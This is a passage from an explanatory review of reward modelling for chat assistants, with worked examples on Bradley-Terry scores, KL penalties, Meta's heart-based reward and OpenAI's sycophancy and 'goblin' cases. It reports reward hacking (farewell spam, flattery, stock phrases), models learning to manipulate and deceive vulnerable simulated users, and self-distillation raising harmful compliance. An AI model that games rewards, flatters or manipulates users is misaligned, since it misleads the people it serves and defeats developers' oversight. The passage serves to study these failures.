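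Du and colleagues acknowledge that their reward depends on predefined lists of requirements and requests, which open conversation doesn't have. The reward is also almost identical to what the Inform and Success metrics measure, so high scores on them mainly show that training raised the quantities it rewarded.

### What people judged

The only direct human comparison between a learned and a hand-written reward comes from Takanobu and colleagues. They showed crowd workers pairs of dialogues for 100 user goals, and three workers judged each pair. On task success, the workers preferred the policy trained on the learned reward 59 times and the one trained on the hand-written reward 10 times, and there were 31 draws. On quality, the result was 56 to 18. However, the workers read conversations between each policy and the rule-based simulator, with sentences filled in from templates.

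Feng and colleagues had ten people rate replies at 50 points in recorded conversations. On average, the raters found their system's replies more appropriate and more fluent than those of two earlier systems, including the one trained on pairs. Six raters did the same for Du and colleagues, using in-car conversations. They found the system's replies more appropriate than those of two strong rivals, and about as fluent as SPACE-3's. Neither group had its system rated without the reward, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the reward contributed. Li and colleagues reported no human judgements.

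No one in these tests used the systems to get something done. A rater who reads one sensible reply can't tell whether the conversation would have led the user to the right hotel. The small trials of ELVIS and the music player are better evidence on that point, because people used those systems and then rated their own experience.

### Recovering the reward from a trained model

Developers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to a chat model after training, to find out what the training rewarded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compared a language model's replies before and after reinforcement learning. If training maximises a reward R minus β times the divergence from the original model π_ref, the best policy π satisfies

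$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

for prompt x and reply y. A reply that became more likely must have had a higher reward than one that became less likely. The last term depends only on the prompt, so the comparison can rank replies to the same question but can't show whether a reply to one question earned more than a reply to another.

The method needs only samples from the trained model and the original. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues mixed one reply from the trained model with four from the original and taught a network to pick out the trained model's reply. The network's score for a reply is the recovered reward. The loss has the same form as the first pick in RewardMLE, except that the ranking comes from the difference between the two models.

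They tested this on models trained with five known rewards, so that they could check the recovered rewards against the originals. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals and agreed with them on 84 to 88 per cent of paired comparisons. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4's preferences were split almost evenly between the new and original models, with the new models' replies preferred 46 to 49 per cent of the time.

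This use of the method drops the assumption that the observed behaviour is good. If the original reward favoured long answers, an accurate reconstruction will too. Beigi and colleagues therefore broke the recovered reward into smaller features. In a model that had learned to write at excessive length, they found features for restating points, adding needless caveats and padding with lists. To identify which features were faults, they needed a set of typically 100 to 500 replies already known to be bad. They scored single replies in their experiments, so the results don't show whether the method could recover a reward that depends on how a whole conversation turns out.

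## Reward models trained on preferences and user reactions

Nobody can write the ideal reply to every message that people send to a chat assistant, and few of those messages have a recorded answer from a skilled operator. But most people can say which of two replies they prefer. Developers collect these choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the assistant to write replies that the model scores highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT. Companies with popular chat products have since added cheaper data on what users do after a reply, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, leaving a heart or continuing to chat.

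### Turning choices into scores

The usual reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which links the scores of two replies to the chance that a person prefers one of them:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. Reply A points out a flaw and reply B praises the plan. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The prediction would be 88 per cent if A led by two points, and 50 per cent if the scores were equal.

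To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training then reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where y_c is the reply that the rater chose and y_r the one that the rater rejected. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The size of each correction is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice, so a choice of A moves the scores a little (0.27) and a choice of B moves them more (0.73). If 60 out of 100 raters choose the praise, the corrections balance when B's score is 0.41 higher than A's.

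The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves it unchanged. If both replies are dangerous, the model learns only which one people dislike less. Lambert describes how the developers of Meta's Llama 2 also used the strength of raters' preferences, subtracting a margin from the difference to force the two scores further apart.

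Bradley-Terry also assumes that a single scale of scores fits all raters. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the model predicts that they choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores can fit raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A 60–40 split produces the same score gap of 0.41 whether every rater is undecided or two groups firmly disagree.

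### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Training against these scores normally includes the distance penalty described earlier as a remedy for language drift, with its strength set by β. Lambert reports that most systems trained on preferences still used it in 2026, and that researchers had applied it to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular. The best possible policy under the penalty follows from the formula that Beigi and colleagues used to recover a reward, solved for the policy instead:

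$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model praises the business plan half the time and points out the flaw the other half, and that 60 per cent of raters prefer praise.

| β | Share of replies that praise the plan after training |
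|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At β = 0.1, the trained model almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer. This happens even though the reward model predicts the raters' choices exactly, because training maximizes the reward score and a small β lets a slight preference determine nearly every response.

The reward model also makes mistakes, and training steers the policy towards replies that it wrongly scores highly. Lambert calls the result *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the replies, measured another way, peaks and then falls. Bai and colleagues showed this in 2022 by splitting a set of preferences in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the models, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains stopped carrying over to the other. This test detects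 errors peculiar to one half of the data, but it would miss errors common to both. For example, if raters in both halves liked flattery, flattery would raise both scores.

Better training data does not always prevent reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on examples of how a policy had exploited it, but the next round of training led to reward hacking again.

### Weighing one reward against another

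A chat assistant should be helpful, safe, truthful and pleasant, and developers often score these qualities separately. One score may come from a preference model, another from a safety classifier or a rubric, and another from a model that predicts users' reactions. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose a reply that points out a flaw scores 1.6 for helpfulness and 0 for predicted approval, while a reply that offers praise scores 1.2 for helpfulness and 1 for predicted approval. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, the weight for approval determines which reply gets the higher total.

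| Reply | Approval weight 0 | Approval weight 0.1 | Approval weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Praises the plan | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.14 |

The order changes at a weight of 0.28. The developer can't tell from the ratings whether 0.1 or 0.3 is right, because each reward model was trained on its own question and nobody asked raters how much helpfulness they would give up for a warmer reply. The developer has to choose the weight, just as the designer of a telephone system had to choose how many turns a success was worth. The weights are also harder to interpret than points per turn, because they depend on the scale of the scores. If the approval scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the order would change at 0.028.

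Some methods automatically adjust the weights on different objectives during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports better trade-offs than with fixed weights across several models and datasets. Because a model learns some objectives sooner than others, *SAW* (2026) gives more weight to those on which the scores of the model's replies still vary most relative to their average. These methods avoid wasting training on objectives that the model has already met, but they can't resolve a real conflict between objectives. In the 2025 experiments, two models always lost accuracy when training made their replies shorter. Adjusting the weights brought little benefit, and someone still had to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter replies.

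### Meta's reward for hearts

The most detailed public account of a reward based on live reactions comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the company's assistant to earn more Love reactions, the hearts users can leave by pressing and holding a message. They argued that paid annotators following guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

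The researchers examined which of several signals correlated with retention, defined as still using the assistant 8 to 14 days after first use. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies that got a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same rise for thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and for thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. These correlations may not be causal, since people who like the assistant may both leave more hearts and stay longer.

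Only about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages received a heart. To get enough examples, Han and colleagues built a set of a million replies in which they raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent. A language model then learned to output the probability p of a heart, given the reply and up to ten earlier turns, by reducing

$$L = -\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. They called this classifier P[Love]. Given one reply with a heart and one without, chosen at random from new conversations, it scored the reply with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. It was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely love.

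They also checked whether P[Love] could predict the effect of changing the assistant. They scored ten earlier versions' replies to the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, though, so the result shows that P[Love] was a good proxy under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking starts with a proxy of this kind.

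The final experiment used three assistants, all trained with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
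| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is clear, but the smaller one is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The difference in scores is easier to interpret. If the aggressive version lost 0.25 points on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply in about 56 per cent of comparisons.

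Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye more often. In one example, the moderate version answered a greeting with a farewell. The aggressive version said "bye" turn after turn to users who typed "ok" or gibberish. The moderate version used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, but Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in it.

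The farewells were the most visible fault, but they probably explain little of the gain. In 100,000 replies, the aggressive version received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" about 2,080 more times. If those extra farewells attracted hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for about two of the 28. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Removing every unwanted "bye" would therefore leave most of the change in place, and we can't tell from the number of hearts whether that change was an improvement. Han and colleagues chose hearts for their link with retention, but they report only hearts, not retention, for the live test.

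The distance penalty could do little about the farewells, because it deters large changes in wording, and a short, ordinary word in the wrong place is a small change. If a model differed from its starting point only in saying "bye" in 2.8 per cent of replies instead of 0.72 per cent, the divergence would be about 0.017, so even with β = 1 the penalty would average less than 0.02 points per reply.

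The helpfulness reward had less influence than its fixed weight suggests. When the weight on P[Love] rose from 0 to 0.3, helpfulness fell from 70 to 54 per cent of the total weight. Each reward model also scored only replies to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the replies that P[Love] scored. Han and colleagues suggest counting P[Love] only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

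Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. By contrast, Cursor's programming assistant learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward was based on its edits to users' code and it lost no reward for code it had not written. The company noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward function. In the telephone systems, a designer's penalty per turn determined when a question was worth asking, whereas here the reward determined this without anyone having chosen the trade-off.

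### What a missing heart means

A user who leaves no heart may have disliked the reply, or may have liked it and moved on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, identify two problems with signals such as clicks, copies and skips. There are no definite negative examples, and some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction of any kind. If only satisfied users leave hearts, then

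$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{satisfied}) \times P(\text{heart} \mid \text{satisfied})$$

Suppose a useful answer satisfies 90 per cent of users, and one in a thousand of those leaves a heart. A warm goodbye satisfies 60 per cent, and three in a thousand of those leave a heart. The goodbye then gets hearts at twice the rate of the answer (0.18 per cent against 0.09), so a perfectly accurate classifier gives it twice the score, and more data of the same kind would not change the ranking.

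Wang and colleagues propose a correction that sorts the training examples into four hidden groups and accounts for the varying chance that a user reacts. In experiments on benchmark datasets, it produced more accurate reward models, and language models trained with them performed better. Such a correction could remove the advantage of goodbyes in the example, but not that of flattery if flattery actually makes users more satisfied.

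Reward models also learn different things from reactions than from preferences. In a comparison, both replies answer the same message, so recognising an emotional topic or a cheerful user does not reduce the Bradley-Terry loss. It does reduce the loss of a classifier trained on separate conversations, because such details help to predict who leaves a heart. Using a public preference dataset, Han and colleagues discarded one reply from each pair, labelled the rest as good or bad, and trained a classifier on them. It was only about 3 per cent less accurate at choosing between two replies than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. However, they derived their labels from direct comparisons of quality, which are much less noisy than hearts left in passing.

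### Engagement as the goal

Meta used user signals much more cautiously in a later project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by *breadth* (how regularly users engage during a test week) and *depth* (how much users engage, among those who engage at all). More conversation therefore counts as success, unlike in the telephone systems, which lost a point for every turn.

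The main reward was a Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices of annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues trusted these choices more than users' reactions because they could control how annotators made them, but the choices were still noisy. On pairs labelled by one annotator, training barely improved the reward model's accuracy, which stayed at around 59 or 60 per cent. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from about 67 to 71 per cent. The models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5 per cent of that month's comparisons, but only 56 to 58 per cent of those from the next three batches.

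They also trained models to predict users' reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions of the models for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation largely matched those of the preference model. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made such models unsuitable as a direct reward.

The first two, delayed feedback and endings, concern timing. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the answer that followed, so the model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A policy can exploit both patterns by asking fewer questions and flattering users more, much as Meta's assistant did to get hearts.

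The other biases come from the conversation around the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied by use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the topic. The model also put too much weight on whether the user had already seemed pleased. If training compares several replies to the same message, any bonus for the topic or the user's mood is the same for all of them and cancels. But the score still reflects the reply itself less than the model's apparent accuracy suggests.

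### The version that failed

Version 12, released in November 2024, was the clearest failure. Before each release, Nie and colleagues measured how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, separately for prompts from real users and from internal testing. Then they measured engagement in a week-long trial with real users.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
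|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and the worst depth result. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, pushing the policy towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They set a limit of 65 per cent on the win rate, with 60 per cent as the ideal, and credit this limit with the recovery of the later versions. Yet version 14 reached 68.1 per cent and had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11 had also exceeded the limit without harm. Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, which they also treat as a warning. Only one version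 clearly failed, so neither rule has been tested much.

The reward model that Nie and colleagues blamed for the failure had learned from annotators' choices, so the failure is no evidence that thumbs-up data is worse. It does show that a preference model can mislead training even when people have labelled its data carefully. Nie and colleagues nevertheless cite it, along with the four biases, as a reason to keep users' reactions out of the reinforcement learning reward. They use their models of thumbs-up and of whether users continue only to help rank candidate replies. The language model writes several replies to a message, and the next version learns to imitate the one ranked highest. This optimizes the signals less strongly, but the ranking can still select replies with flattering endings and so teach the next version to prefer them.

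Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so that emojis could not affect the reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns. The researchers also tried to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores, but this selected four times too many romantic and role-play conversations, because longer conversations received lower scores. Bradley-Terry training gives no reason to expect scores to be comparable across prompts. Choosing prompts by how much their replies' scores varied worked better.

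Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, which was the method's goal, but this doesn't show that users were better off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not be the cause, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, but the result is a reason not to treat engagement as a measure of benefit.

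### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot told one user that a joke plan for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring an earlier version the next day.

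OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and acknowledges that the signals' relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have contributed to sycophancy. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

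The weighted sum shows how this could happen. In the business-plan example, the helpfulness scores stay the same, but a large enough weight on approval gives the praising response the higher total. OpenAI gives neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so its explanation remains an informed judgement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries present the cause more firmly, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. They also report that the restored version, from late March, was among those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called too sycophantic, so the signal added in April can't be the whole explanation.

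OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the release. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off because it was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

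The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which measured much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. If users like flattery, it raises both the reward and the trial results.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others appropriately. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, but a trial that reports average approval would be unlikely to reveal such a pattern.

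OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That requires a measure of long-term satisfaction that flattery doesn't also raise, and daily return had favoured the faulty update. Long-term outcomes are also hard to predict from a single reply, as Han and colleagues warn in the case of retention.

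OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when trials with users look good. Its next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

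## How a wrong reward shows in conversation, and what corrects it

Flattery and misplaced goodbyes were easy to see once people looked at the replies. Many faults start smaller, with a word or an opening phrase that scores slightly better than the alternatives. Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, whatever the reason for their score, so a slight advantage can make an occasional phrase common over many updates.

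### A true part and a spurious part

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward for a reply y to a prompt x into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\, q(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x,y)$$

Here q is the true quality of the reply, s is a feature that earned credit in the training data without making replies better, and α is the weight on quality. Suppose α is 0.6 and a user asks why their wifi keeps dropping. A plain, useful answer has a quality of 0.9 and little of the spurious feature (0.2). An effusive answer that misses the problem has a quality of 0.4 and a great deal of the feature (1.0). Their rewards are

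$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62 \qquad\quad 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 1.0 = 0.64$$

The worse answer wins by 0.02 points.

A developer who tested this reward on ordinary replies would probably approve of it. Gans adds a vague answer with a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The starting model gives the useful and the vague answer 49 per cent of the time each, and the effusive one 2 per cent of the time. Reward and quality correlate at 0.88 across that model's replies, because the effusive reply, which breaks the pattern, is so rare. The table shows what the best policy does under the usual distance penalty, where a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

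| β | Useful | Vague | Effusive | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces vague answers with useful ones, and quality rises. Once the vague answers are gone, the only way to raise the reward further is to collect the 0.02 points, and quality falls far below where it started. The reward rises in every row, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

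### Which habits grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Let g be 1 if a reply shows some habit and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy π* changes the frequency of the habit by

$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(g=1) - \Pr_{\text{ref}}(g=1) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)$$

where the covariance is over the original model's replies and Z(x) is the average of the exponential term. A habit spreads if it tends to accompany high scores, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the habit caused the score or did the user any good. Under weak optimisation, it is enough to compare the average score of replies with the habit and without it. Under strong optimisation the few highest-scoring replies dominate, so a habit can spread even if replies that show it score worse on average. A habit that the original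 model never shows has a covariance of zero, which means this kind of training can't select it.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeable replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and more accurate on the rest, a difference that an overall average would hide.

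The tilt towards agreement comes from the people who compared the replies. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, the tilt depends on the average log-odds of choosing the agreeable reply, not on a simple majority vote. Suppose raters choose that reply 55 per cent of the time in nine comparisons and 5 per cent of the time in a tenth. The average is −0.11, so the reward favours correction even though most raters chose agreement in nine of the ten comparisons. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that the tilt is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, since that person may share the mistake in it. Every thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

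### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one verbal habit to the reward that produced it. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody was very worried.

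Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in replies from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so its replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

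The rest of the explanation lay in the training. OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with those words higher. Nobody had intended the reward to favour creature metaphors, which were presumably one of many ways to sound playful.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The same network writes both kinds of reply, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. OpenAI thinks a second route then helped the habit spread. Developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions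 of goblins and gremlins, as well as excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Each model could therefore learn the habit from the previous one without being rewarded for it.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its programming assistant.

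The evidence that the reward favoured the words is good because the comparison held the task constant. The evidence on how the habit spread is weaker because OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward, or without the reused outputs, to see whether the habit went away. The habit was also unusually easy to investigate because anyone can search for the word "goblin", whereas searching for a single word would not have found the flattery in GPT-4o.

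Filtering reused outputs for visible faults may not be enough either. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own replies, without a reward. In each round, the model wrote replies with a short cue in its context, such as the word "Excellent", and was then trained to reply the same way without the cue. The prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely. After training with "Excellent" as the cue, Qwen3 14B complied with 97 per cent of a separate, broader set of harmful requests, up from 31 per cent. When simulated users praised its refusals instead, compliance still rose to as much as 64 per cent. An instruction not to help had no such effect when used as the cue, and neither did randomly chosen harmless prompts. Abdel Sadek and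 colleagues picked the stage of training with the highest harm scores, so these figures are close to the worst case. Still, a filter applied to the first round of training data would have found only safe replies.

### A counsellor that says "Okay"

Baldo and colleagues, most of them from the health company Sword Health, saw a reward go wrong in longer conversations. They had trained a language model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model that learned from the choices of clinical psychologists, who were better qualified than the raters behind most reward models. They checked the results with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays 50 different patients and another grades each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

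Over 200 training steps, the reward model's score kept rising, while the benchmark score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The table of wifi answers shows the same pattern with invented numbers, but these scores come from real replies.

The replies had become formulaic. The share that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. In one conversation, a counsellor asked whether the patient had been able to pause when irritation built up, and the patient answered, "Kinda took over". The trained model said "Okay", recapped the patient's week, brought up a family brunch that morning and gave three exercises in a bulleted list. A counsellor might reasonably do any of these things once, but the model did something similar with patient after patient.

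The method that Baldo and colleagues propose, Dynalize, looks for such habits while training is under way:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups that answer the same prompt. It sees their scores and whether each one beat its group's average.
2. It looks for faults in the replies that scored well, since those are the ones training is about to reinforce. If it finds the same fault in at least two groups, it can write a penalty, a short description that someone could check against a single reply. Each round adds at most one.
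3. A smaller model checks every new reply against all the current penalties.
4. A penalty is dropped once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score, h_j is 1 if the reply shows fault j and 0 if not, and λ is 0.5. This is the reverse of the repair that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made to hand-written rewards, where the program learned a correction from people's judgements. Here the main reward is learned and the corrections are written, by a machine.

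The large model wrote 20 penalties for the counselling task. They covered asking several questions at once, explaining brain science that nobody had asked about, and telling patients they had realised something when they had not yet done so. "Okay" again appeared in more and more replies until a penalty covered it. The benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. The table gives the scores by criterion, where "end" is the average over the last quarter of training.

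| Criterion | Reward model alone, best point | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

At least by this measure, the wrong reward mostly made the counsellor tiresome. Without penalties, about half of the decline was in natural communication, which covers repeated phrases and templates, while clinical accuracy fell much less.

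The measure is open to doubt because language models played the patients, wrote the penalties, applied them and graded the conversations, and one model, GLM 5.2, did three of those four jobs. Baldo and colleagues had two other models regrade the same conversations. Both sets of grades showed a difference in the same direction, with final gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points against the original 0.45. A bias peculiar to one grader is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all three could share a bias. The comparison also rests on only one counselling run of each kind. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment, because the data came from real patients and will stay private, and the reward model is proprietary. They could repeat a second experiment on short stories, which used public data and also favoured penalties. Its final benchmark score, out of 100, was 54.8 with the reward model alone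 and 60.5 with penalties.

### Habits outside the scored reply

In the short-story runs without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each story. The reward model didn't score that text, yet the share of reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, grew from 1 to 59 per cent. Because the reasoning influences the story, training can reinforce whatever appears in the reasoning behind a high-scoring story. Developers read reasoning text to check what a model is doing, and they learn less from it when it contains stock phrases.

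A reward model that scores a single reply can't detect that the last three replies also began with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one using the conversation so far. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Some of the same penalties emerged, such as those for stacked questions and questions that offer a choice of answers. There were also new penalties, including those for praising patients for ordinary remarks and closing with a ritual "Anything else?"

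The other obvious remedy is to fix the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new comparisons from the faults they had found. In each, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and already had a high score, and the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and the policy trained with it went wrong in the same way as before.

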